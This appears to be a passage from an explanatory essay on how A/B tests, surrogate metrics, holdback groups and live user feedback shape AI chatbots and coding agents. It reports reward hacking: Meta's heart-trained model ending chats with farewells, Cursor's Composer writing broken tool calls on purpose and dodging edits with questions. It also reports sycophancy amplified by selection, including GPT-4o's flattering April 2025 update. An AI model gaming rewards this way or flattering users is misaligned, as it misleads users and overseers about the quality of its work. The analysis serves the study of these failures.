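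*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions that this calculation needs. Assignment to variants must be as good as random, which the experiment ensures. The relationship between short-term behaviour and long-term outcome must be the same in the older data as in the experiment. The third, called the surrogacy assumption, is that once we know S and X, also knowing which variant a user got doesn't improve our prediction of Y.

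Surrogacy fails if a chatbot gains active days by leaving answers unfinished, because its irritated users are more likely to quit later than equally active users of a chatbot that finishes its answers. The older data can also mislead, because enthusiasts use a product more and stay longer, whether or not the extra use keeps them there. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this can produce the "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

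Still, surrogates often work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, the index's effect estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A targeting policy based on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo. But in most of the experience Sigerson and colleagues collected, it was hard to do better than the short-term version of the long-term metric. At Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

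The experts agreed that effects rarely change sign, but named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. Facebook once removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, and disabling the terms against clickbait and ad farms mattered most. After one month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

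Netflix's 95% may be too optimistic for chatbots, because chatbot updates mostly change content quality. Two months is also a short horizon. The published examples that Sigerson and colleagues cite come from search, video, social media and similar services rather than chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that a reward model at Meta predicted live rates of heart reactions well, but caution that retention can be much harder to model.

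Google's advertising experiments show how to measure a slow effect directly. Users who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, which Google calls ads blindness. If more ads raise clicks by 5% at first but users gradually become 8% less likely to click on any given ad, total clicks end up 3.4% lower than without the extra ads. In a long A/B test, the immediate effect of the extra ads varies with the season and other system updates, which can hide the slower change in users.

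To separate what users had learned from their immediate response to a change, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, added a period after the test in which both groups got identical treatment. Any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what the groups experienced earlier. To track the learning during the test, they also gave the new treatment to a fresh random sample of users each day. Those users saw the same ads that day as the long-term group but had spent almost all their time before that with the old version.

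After each of ten changes to ad load and ranking, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, with the same learning rate each time. The studies usually took about three months each, so Google built models that predict the long-term effect from ad quality. This work led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, whereas short-term tests could have supported adding more. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business.

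### A surrogate compared with a value function

Reinforcement learning handles delayed rewards with a value function, which gives the expected total future reward from each state. An agent can then judge an action by the state it leads to, without waiting for the final result. A surrogate index does the same for a user's state after a week. Surrogacy corresponds to the Markov assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

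But a value function is specific to a policy, and the index comes from people who used the old product. So it predicts what would happen if users had the new variant for a week and then went back to the old one. A release continues to affect users after the test week, and Sigerson and colleagues note that this violates the usual surrogacy assumption.

By the policy improvement theorem, if switching to a new policy for one step and then returning to the old one is at least as good in every state as keeping the old one, switching permanently is at least as good too. An A/B test can't confirm that this condition holds in every state, because it shows only an average over current users. Suppose a new variant gains 1 point per week among the 90% of users who are not yet tired of the chatbot and loses 5 points among the 10% who are. The average is a gain of 0.4 points. If months with the new variant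 raise the share of tired users to 30%, the same effects average to a loss of 0.8 points.

An agent can also keep correcting its value function as its policy changes. A company needs long-run experiments to do the same with its index. To learn the index from experiments alone, it needs at least as many of these experiments as the index has components, and few companies have that many.

### When users or variants affect each other

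An A/B test predicts the effect of a full release only if one person's result doesn't depend on which variant other people get. This isn't true in marketplaces, because sellers compete. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) studied a rise in the fees that Airbnb charges hosts in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. When they randomised individual listings, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. They also randomised whole clusters of similar listings, so that close competitors mostly paid the same fee. The estimated loss was then 19.76% smaller, at about 0.28 bookings per listing. In the individual test, some guests had probably switched to nearby listings with the lower fee, which would have widened the gap between the groups. Cluster randomisation reduces this problem, but it also substantially reduces statistical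 power.

People mostly use chatbots alone, so this kind of competition should matter less. It could matter in shared work, for instance when one programmer's agent writes code that has to be extended by a colleague's agent running a different variant.

Variants can also affect each other through training data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines a test in which a recommender promoted recent content in a random 25% of countries. People in the other countries also watched more of this content, especially where tastes overlapped with those in the test countries. Both algorithms were learning from the same pool of data, so the old one also learned from how people responded to the new one's recommendations.

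When two algorithms share data during a test, the worse one can win. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, analyse a greedy algorithm that always recommends whatever has done best so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option after some unlucky results, and its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores, it can use the results of trying doubtful options without having to try them itself. Its regret then stays below a fixed limit, so it wins the test, but after a full release the other algorithm is no longer running to supply that data. Li and colleagues suggest checking the result by raising the apparent winner's share of traffic in steps. If the product's overall performance falls as that share grows, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

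Two chatbots whose weights stay fixed during a test can't learn from each other in this way, but either one can learn from the other if the company keeps training it on pooled conversations during the test. Training each variant only on its own users' data prevents this, but leaves both with less data to train on, especially the variant with less traffic.

### Holdback groups

Individual tests can miss small or slow effects that add up. Suppose each of 20 releases lowers retention by 0.05 percentage points. Detecting one such loss would take about 10 million users per variant. A long-term holdback group, which stays on the old product while everyone else gets the releases, can reveal the total. If the group contains 1% of 10 million users, the company can detect a cumulative difference of about 0.36 points, well below the total loss of 1 point.

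Spotify's *Cumulative holdback evaluation* describes holdback groups, which typically contain 1–5% of users and last for weeks or months. The combined effect measured with these groups is often smaller than the sum of the effects measured in individual tests. According to GrowthBook, which sells experimentation software, Airbnb found that adding up its test results gave twice the holdback result, or 1.3 times after a correction for the winner's curse. If the correction was accurate, luck explained about 70% of the excess. The rest presumably came from gains that faded and features that competed for the same users' attention.

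For an AI product, a holdback means keeping an old model running and denying some people the improvements in newer ones. Withholding a safety fix to measure its effect is also hard to justify. The result is again a single number, now for 20 releases instead of one, so no one could tell which release caused a decline. Statsig describes how Facebook ended its holdback every six months and started a new one. This narrowed any decline to a particular half-year, but it also left less time for slow effects to appear. After six months, the group without the full clickbait rules might still have looked like a success.

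## When deployment data becomes training reward

A product's logs are much more detailed than the single number from an A/B test or a holdback group. They record whether a user replied to a message, added a heart to it, or deleted code the model had suggested. At least one company has used such records to update its model within hours.

### Learning from the outputs that people keep

Users can steer training without anyone defining a reward. People publish the answers they like and discard the rest, and developers then train the next model on text from the web. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained on web data that included text people had made with GPT-3. The paper argues that repeated deployment of this kind has an implicit reward, a quantity that the process in effect maximises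 although nobody specified it.

They prove that fine-tuning a model on its own accepted outputs moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for the others. Fine-tuning here means further training on examples of good outputs.

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives output y to prompt x. The average reward J is then the share of outputs that people accept. From N sampled outputs with rewards Rᵢ, REINFORCE estimates the gradient of J as

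∇J ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Rejected outputs have a reward of 0 and drop out. If N₊ outputs remain, and Σ₊ means a sum over those, the estimate is

∇J ≈ (N₊/N) × (1/N₊) Σ₊ ∇log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of the accepted outputs, (1/N₊) Σ₊ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ). The REINFORCE gradient is the gradient of that average multiplied by the fraction of outputs accepted, so the two methods' steps point in the same direction and differ only in length. If people accept 52 outputs out of 1,000, the REINFORCE step is 5.2% as long as the fine-tuning step at the same learning rate.

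The proof assumes that the outputs came from the current weights, which is true only for the first step. After that the model has changed and the data have not. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, showed what the later steps still achieve, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short derivation. Let u be the probability of an output under the new weights divided by its probability under the model that produced it, and let E₀ be an average over that earlier model's outputs. Then J = E₀[uR]. Since u is never less than 1 + log u,

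J ≥ E₀[(1 + log u)R]

Fine-tuning on the accepted outputs maximises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the acceptance rate J. The bound equals J when u = 1 and loosens as the model changes. For an accepted output that has become four times as likely, u is 4 but 1 + log u is about 2.4. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that training on successes alone keeps a model close to the one that produced them, which limits progress until someone collects new outputs. Deploying the next model provides those outputs.

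### Pooling old and new outputs

The web also contains outputs from older models. Suppose a fraction λ of the accepted outputs come from an older model, which gives output y the probability π_old(y|x). The second proposition of Corrêa and colleagues is that fine-tuning on the mixture is REINFORCE with an effective reward for accepted outputs of

(1 − λ) + λ · π_old(y|x)/π(y|x)

Strictly, the ratio should also be multiplied by the new model's acceptance rate over the old model's, a factor that the proof leaves out.

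Plain pooling already meets this condition, because the ratio describes what the pool does to the gradient. But the effective reward is no longer 0 or 1. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, A and B. The old model gives A 40% of the time and B 10%, the new model gives A 10% and B 40%, and both models fail the other half of the time. If the pool contains equal amounts of data from each model, A has an effective reward of 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, and B has 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Training on the pool therefore pulls the new model back towards A, even though people accept both answers.

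To remove this pull, the developer would have to weight each old output by the inverse ratio, π/π_old, which requires the probabilities the old model gave to its outputs. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, note that they lacked these probabilities for the public chat logs they used, and web text does not include them either. For pooled data, Corrêa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the whole process is a special case of REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, because the pool also rewards resemblance to older models.

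### The planning experiment

Corrêa and colleagues tested the process on Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, using three kinds of planning puzzle. In Blocksworld the model plans how to restack blocks, in Rovers it schedules the work of robots on Mars, and in Sokoban it plans how to push boxes through a maze. The model attempted 1,000 tasks of each kind. A program called VAL checked every plan, and the successful attempts became training data for the next generation.

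| Puzzle | Solved by the original model | Solved by generation 1 | Solved by generation 5 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 154.0 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 205.6 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 96.6 | 196% |

These are averages over three runs. Most of the improvement came in the first three generations, and even the fifth failed on about 80% to 90% of the tasks. The model was tested on the same tasks it trained on, so it may partly have memorized its own earlier solutions. Memorization doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, because the original model mostly found Blocksworld plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35.

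The procedure differs from the propositions in two ways. For each generation, Corrêa and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the pooled successes of all previous generations, so most of the data did not come from the model being trained. They also kept only the solution with the shortest plan for each task, which adds a preference for short plans to the implicit reward. The results were worse when they kept several solutions per task or broke ties at random.

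Most of the gain came from selection. When Corrêa and colleagues trained on all Blocksworld attempts, right or wrong, the fifth generation solved 79.3 tasks, even though it had 4,017 training examples and the selected set had 356. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for personality traits such as sycophancy and superstitious optimism. When they fine-tuned each model on its predecessor's unselected outputs, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. In one set of 270 trials, only 12 showed a clear increase.

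Traits did grow when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. They treated the newest model's outputs as the preferred ones, to imitate users whose tastes shift to match the product. Superstitious optimism increased over successive cycles in most settings, but the growth mostly disappeared when each cycle started from the original model. A company that keeps training the same weights on fresh preferences therefore runs a greater risk of drift than one that restarts from an older model for each release.

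VAL never accepts a wrong plan, whereas people share answers that are wrong but convincing, or merely funny. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled a less exact filter. A user sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is how much the user likes it. If K is very large and the next model reproduces the picked outputs perfectly, then

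p_new(x) = p_old(x) · exp(r(x))/Z

This is the exponential weights update again, with single outputs in place of chatbots and a step size of 1. After t rounds, the model is the same as if it had been trained once to maximize r with a penalty of strength 1/t on distance from the original model. That objective is the standard one in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The penalty weakens with every round, and in the end only the best-liked outputs remain. Mixing in enough data from other sources prevents this collapse.

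Here r is whatever makes people choose an output, which may not be its quality. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that if some people choose maliciously, users' average satisfaction can oscillate instead of rising. In the model from *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), people's tastes also shift towards what they see, and an output with an early lead can come to dominate. Corrêa and colleagues worry that such an implicit reward could work against a developer's safety training, but their puzzle experiment did not test this.

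### Meta's reward for hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a message with a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues used these hearts as an explicit reward, partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users who gave hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active one to two weeks later, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

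The team trained a reward model, which scores responses for use in training, on a million examples from live conversations. They labeled each response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Because hearts were so rare in the raw data, they raised the share of positive examples to 10%. The model estimated the probability that a given response in a given conversation would receive a heart.

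A missing heart does not mean the user disliked the message. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) lists this lack of definite negatives and selection bias as the two main problems with implicit feedback. At Meta, the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the low scores.

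The team checked the reward model against past A/B tests. They computed its average score for ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rate measured in the live tests. Even with only ten versions, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is about 0.8. GitHub Copilot's team had found no such offline score, but Meta's task was easier because its score predicts the same reaction that the live test measures.

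An A/B test needs users and can only evaluate a variant that already exists. A reward model that reproduces past test results can score responses that no user has seen, so training can optimize the metric directly. Meta sampled four responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and updated the model towards it. A run of about 10,000 steps, with 128 prompts each, takes one or two days and involves scoring around 5 million responses. These scores are estimates and can be systematically wrong.

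Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Training used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward for all three, and only the weight on hearts differed. Each version then received at least a million prompts in a live test.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
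|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 implies, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta randomised users, and one person's prompts tend to be alike. This matters less for the 28% gain because it is so much larger.

The version with the highest weight on hearts showed clear reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it is meant to measure. It ended conversations before the user had finished, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and it answered gibberish with repeated farewells. People often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Han and colleagues suggest counting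 the heart reward only for responses that also score well on helpfulness.

Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas Daniel Paleka expected selection for retention to produce more. So the side effects depend heavily on which reaction a company rewards. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) had found the same dependence in BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot. The researchers generated 20 candidate responses at a time and picked the one with the highest predicted chance of getting a given reaction. Selecting for any reply raised the share of controversial responses from 17% to 24.5%, and the share that asked for information from 32.5% to 47.5%. Selecting for a joyful reply of at least five words cut controversial responses to 8.5%.

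### Cursor's live training

Cursor is a coding tool that SpaceX now owns and calls Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*). Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained Tab with policy gradients directly on users' reactions, without a reward model.

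In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a policy that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only above that threshold. The same algebra works for any threshold c, with a reward of 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones.

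The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed if people used the tool as much as before. The gain came from interrupting programmers less. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, then for every 100 suggestions the old model made, the number rejected would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

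A policy gradient is unbiased only if the actions came from the policy being updated. After each update, Cursor therefore had to release the new model and collect new reactions from users, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million in that time. Few products have enough traffic to repeat this cycle several times a day.

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs the new version on offline tests and releases it if no score has dropped significantly.

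Cursor uses users' behaviour to guide training and offline tests to decide on the release, which is the reverse of Copilot's approach. Cursor also ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5, in which the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

### Two exploits, and whether users prevent cheating

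Composer's training produced two kinds of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, which the agent has to write in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded interactions with invalid calls, and Composer began to write broken calls on purpose for tasks it was likely to fail.

Discarding an example has the same effect on a simple policy gradient as giving it a reward of 0. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and Composer would succeed at a task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call effectively earns 0 because it is discarded, so training shifts probability towards broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

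The other exploit was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so asking a question avoided any penalty. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The team caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits.

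Tab's reward deliberately includes the same incentive, since showing no suggestion earns 0, which is better than showing one that will probably fail. This does little harm in Tab because the programmer just keeps typing, but when Composer answers a request for a change with a question, the user still needs the change.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but that real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will notice. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. That is true by definition, but in both exploits the reward did not reflect users' dissatisfaction. In one, Cursor's own data processing had removed the failed calls. In the other, the model asked a question instead of making an edit, so users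 had nothing to reject.

Users probably prevent some kinds of cheating. A model in a simulation might write code that works only for the test it has to pass. A programmer would probably delete such code, and Composer would lose the reward for lasting edits. This protection is weaker for faults that show up late. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so code that causes trouble a month later still looks like a success. The protection fails altogether when users like the result of the cheating. At Meta, the version that said goodbye most often also received the most hearts, and Meta would have released it if it had judged the live test on hearts alone.

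Live training is only one of the ways Cursor improves its models. Cursor attributes the improvements in a later version, Composer 2.5, to larger-scale training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the reinforcement learning for that version used a simulated copy of the company's coding tool.

### Learning from corrections

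A rejection shows that a suggestion was wrong but not what would have been right. Two systems from 2026 try to get more information from what people do next.

Tencent's Echo trains the code completion in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant. When CodeBuddy suggests a completion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has moved on, and takes whatever code is now between them as the correct answer. Another language model trims this code to a sensible length for a suggestion, and filters remove errors and passwords. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of suggestions accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% at Tencent Cloud over five months, and from 25.0% to 37.6% among outside users.

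A model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions, as Tab did. At Tencent, however, the model's share of all code also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The team kept improving its data processing during the five months, so the extra data alone do not explain the gain.

Echo trains the model by imitation, without a reward. Its examples include code that the model would hardly ever have produced itself, so REINFORCE would almost never reinforce it. The model also learns people's shortcuts, since a quick workaround counts as correct if the programmer leaves it in place.

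Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's next message. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a whole sentence and complains. The method computes the probability of every token in that sentence twice, once as before and once with the complaint added to the prompt. The credit for token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | prompt, complaint, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens)

Conditioning the model on the complaint makes the superfluous words less likely, so they get negative credit, while the "yes" may stay about as likely. A policy gradient then uses these per-word values instead of a single reward for the whole response.

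After training on about 14,000 real conversations, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark for following instructions. A 4-billion-weight version rose from 37.9 to 46.1 but lost 1.2 points on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. The credit assigned in training depends on how well the model interprets complaints. People who leave without writing anything provide no signal, though a company that cares about retention would most want to learn from them.

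### The loops compared

| Loop | Length of cycle | Unit of feedback | Who or what computes the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release after an A/B test, as at Copilot | Usually at least a week of testing | Average over all users of a variant | People choose a variant |
| Sharing and retraining, as in Corrêa and colleagues | One model generation | An output that someone kept | Fine-tuning on kept outputs |
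| Tencent's Echo | Repeated improvements over five months | The code a programmer left in place | Fine-tuning on that code |
| Meta's reward for hearts | One or two days of training, then a live test | A message with or without a heart | Training on the best-scoring of four responses |
| Cursor's Composer | About five hours | A user's response to the agent's work | Reinforcement learning on live interactions |
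| Cursor's Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | One suggestion | Policy gradient |

Tab, Composer and Meta's chatbot are literal cases of reinforcement learning. Sharing outputs and retraining on them comes close when the outputs are recent and users choose consistently.

People also do different work in the faster loops. Cursor releases a new Composer every five hours, too often for anyone to weigh a dozen metrics for each release as Copilot's team did. Instead, Cursor's staff decide what counts as a reward and watch for signs that the reward has gone wrong. Both of their fixes changed how the reward was computed, and training then changed the model's behaviour.

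The cycles may become longer again as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. It will also be harder to trace to its cause. Dong and colleagues expect this difficulty when a programming task lasts days or weeks, because many of the agent's proposals will have contributed to the code the programmer keeps.

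## How launch metrics get gamed without anyone intending it

Cursor's Composer learned to write broken tool calls because its training reward let those calls escape a penalty. Reward hacking can also happen at a company that doesn't train any of its models on the launch metric. If candidate models with more of some trait tend to score higher on the metric, releasing the top scorer tends to increase that trait, even if nobody at the company knows the trait exists.

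### Helpfulness and flattery in one score

Suppose a chatbot's rating is the sum of its helpfulness and its flattery. Among the candidates engineers produce, the two are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point for helpfulness and 2 points for flattery. The company tests four candidates, measures their ratings perfectly and releases the highest-rated one.

The ratings have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 points. The best of four leads the average by 1.03 standard deviations, or 2.30 points. Flattery accounts for four-fifths of the variance in ratings, so on average it also accounts for four-fifths of the winner's lead. The release therefore raises flattery by 1.84 points and helpfulness by 0.46, but the company sees only the combined gain of 2.30.

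Flattery rises more than usefulness because the candidates differ more in flattery, even though users value a point of each equally. This may be common in practice, because a small change in training can alter a chatbot's tone, while making it noticeably more useful is hard. A batch of candidates may therefore vary a lot in tone and little in usefulness.

Helpfulness still improves on average, so users may gain overall. They lose if each point of flattery harms them more than a quarter of a point of helpfulness benefits them. Results also vary a good deal by chance, and in about 31% of such releases the winner is less helpful than the average candidate.

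Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula that doesn't need normal distributions. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user, and they consider picking the best of several responses. The algebra is the same for picking the best of K variants:

expected change in a trait g = K · Cov(g, Uᴷ⁻¹)

Here U is a candidate's rank on the metric, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The winner's rank has density KUᴷ⁻¹, so weighting every candidate's trait by that density and averaging gives the winner's average trait. Because the weights average 1, the difference between this and the average across all candidates is a covariance, which gives the formula. That covariance is the selection term of the Price equation for a launch that gives all the traffic to the winner.

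When K randomly chosen candidates are tested together, one that ranks above a fraction U of all candidates wins with probability Uᴷ⁻¹. As K grows, this probability falls towards zero for all but the top candidates, so the winners increasingly come from the top. Suppose flattering variants make up half of the top tenth of candidates, half of the bottom fifth and none of the rest, or 15% overall. Their average rank is below the middle, and if the company tests two candidates at a time, only 11.5% of winners are flattering. With four candidates, 17% are, and with ten, 33%. So a company could turn a drift away from flattery into a drift towards it just by testing more candidates.

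Training on a reward follows nearly the same rule. Shapira and colleagues show that when training maximises a reward r with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the change in a trait is proportional to its covariance with exp(βr), where β is the optimisation strength. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration tested.

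### Bing's profitable fault

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at the search engine Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search, so the broken version looked like a great success.

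When search results are bad, people search again, which adds queries, and they click on more advertisements, because the ads look more relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if Bing had trusted these metrics, it would have made its results worse on purpose. They compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers.

The variant that exploited the metrics came from a programming mistake, not a learning algorithm, and it would have passed on those metrics if people had not looked at the results. Reward hacking in the outer loop therefore requires only a source of variation and a metric that a harmful change can raise. Describing the loop as reinforcement learning is useful here because it directs attention to the reward, but it would be misleading to infer that a learner must be pursuing that reward.

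To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries per month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

The total number of queries on a search engine is the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users, so a change can affect only the other two factors. Suppose people have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each. If worse results raise this to 2.4 queries per session but cut sessions to 9.5, total queries rise by 14% even though people come back less often. Kohavi and colleagues recommend raising sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people return more. Queries per session should fall, but only if people complete their tasks, since a fall can also mean that they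 gave up. Revenue should rise only if the increase does not reduce engagement measures such as sessions per user.

This repair works when people come back because the product helped them. Thirteen years later, OpenAI used a similar measure, ChatGPT's daily return rate, and a flattering model did well on it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The fullest account of how OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the model, each with a slightly different training recipe. The company then ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the answers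 of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A team member told the reporters that HH had seemed off. It was too eager to prolong conversations, and it praised users in exaggerated language.

The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. Either way, managers had to weigh good numbers against a subjective objection, and they launched because of the numbers.

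OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious reports, including one of ChatGPT praising a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about a day.

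That version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding. The outer loop had combined those gains with the flattery in one model, and a company that can only choose among whole models cannot keep one without the other.

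### What training caused and what selection caused

OpenAI's explanations mostly concern training. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, from 2 May, it says that the new reward from users' thumbs ratings, together with the other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that staff found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

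Training on users' approval probably made HH flattering, and the A/B test then favoured it, so this is not a case of gaming by selection alone. How much each contributed depends on the versions that OpenAI did not release.

Suppose GG had flattered users in 10% of its answers and HH in 30%. If the tested versions averaged 25%, training would have raised flattery by 15 percentage points and choosing HH would have added 5. If they averaged 12%, training would have added 2 points and choosing HH 18. OpenAI's two accounts don't give these rates for HH or the other versions. It is also unclear whether the other finalists were trained with the same reward from thumbs ratings.

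The decision to launch mattered separately from the choice of HH. Even if every finalist had been equally flattering, so that choosing HH over the others made no difference, OpenAI could still have kept GG. All 20 points in this example reached the public because the company trusted the A/B test over its testers. The public record supports this part of the explanation well, since OpenAI says it launched because of the positive signals from users and calls that the wrong decision.

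The A/B test was also poorly suited to correcting the training, because it too relied partly on thumbs ratings and paired comparisons. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on the answers people preferred in paired comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to the Journal. If training and testing both reward approval, a model that learns in training to win approval by flattery will pass the test the same way.

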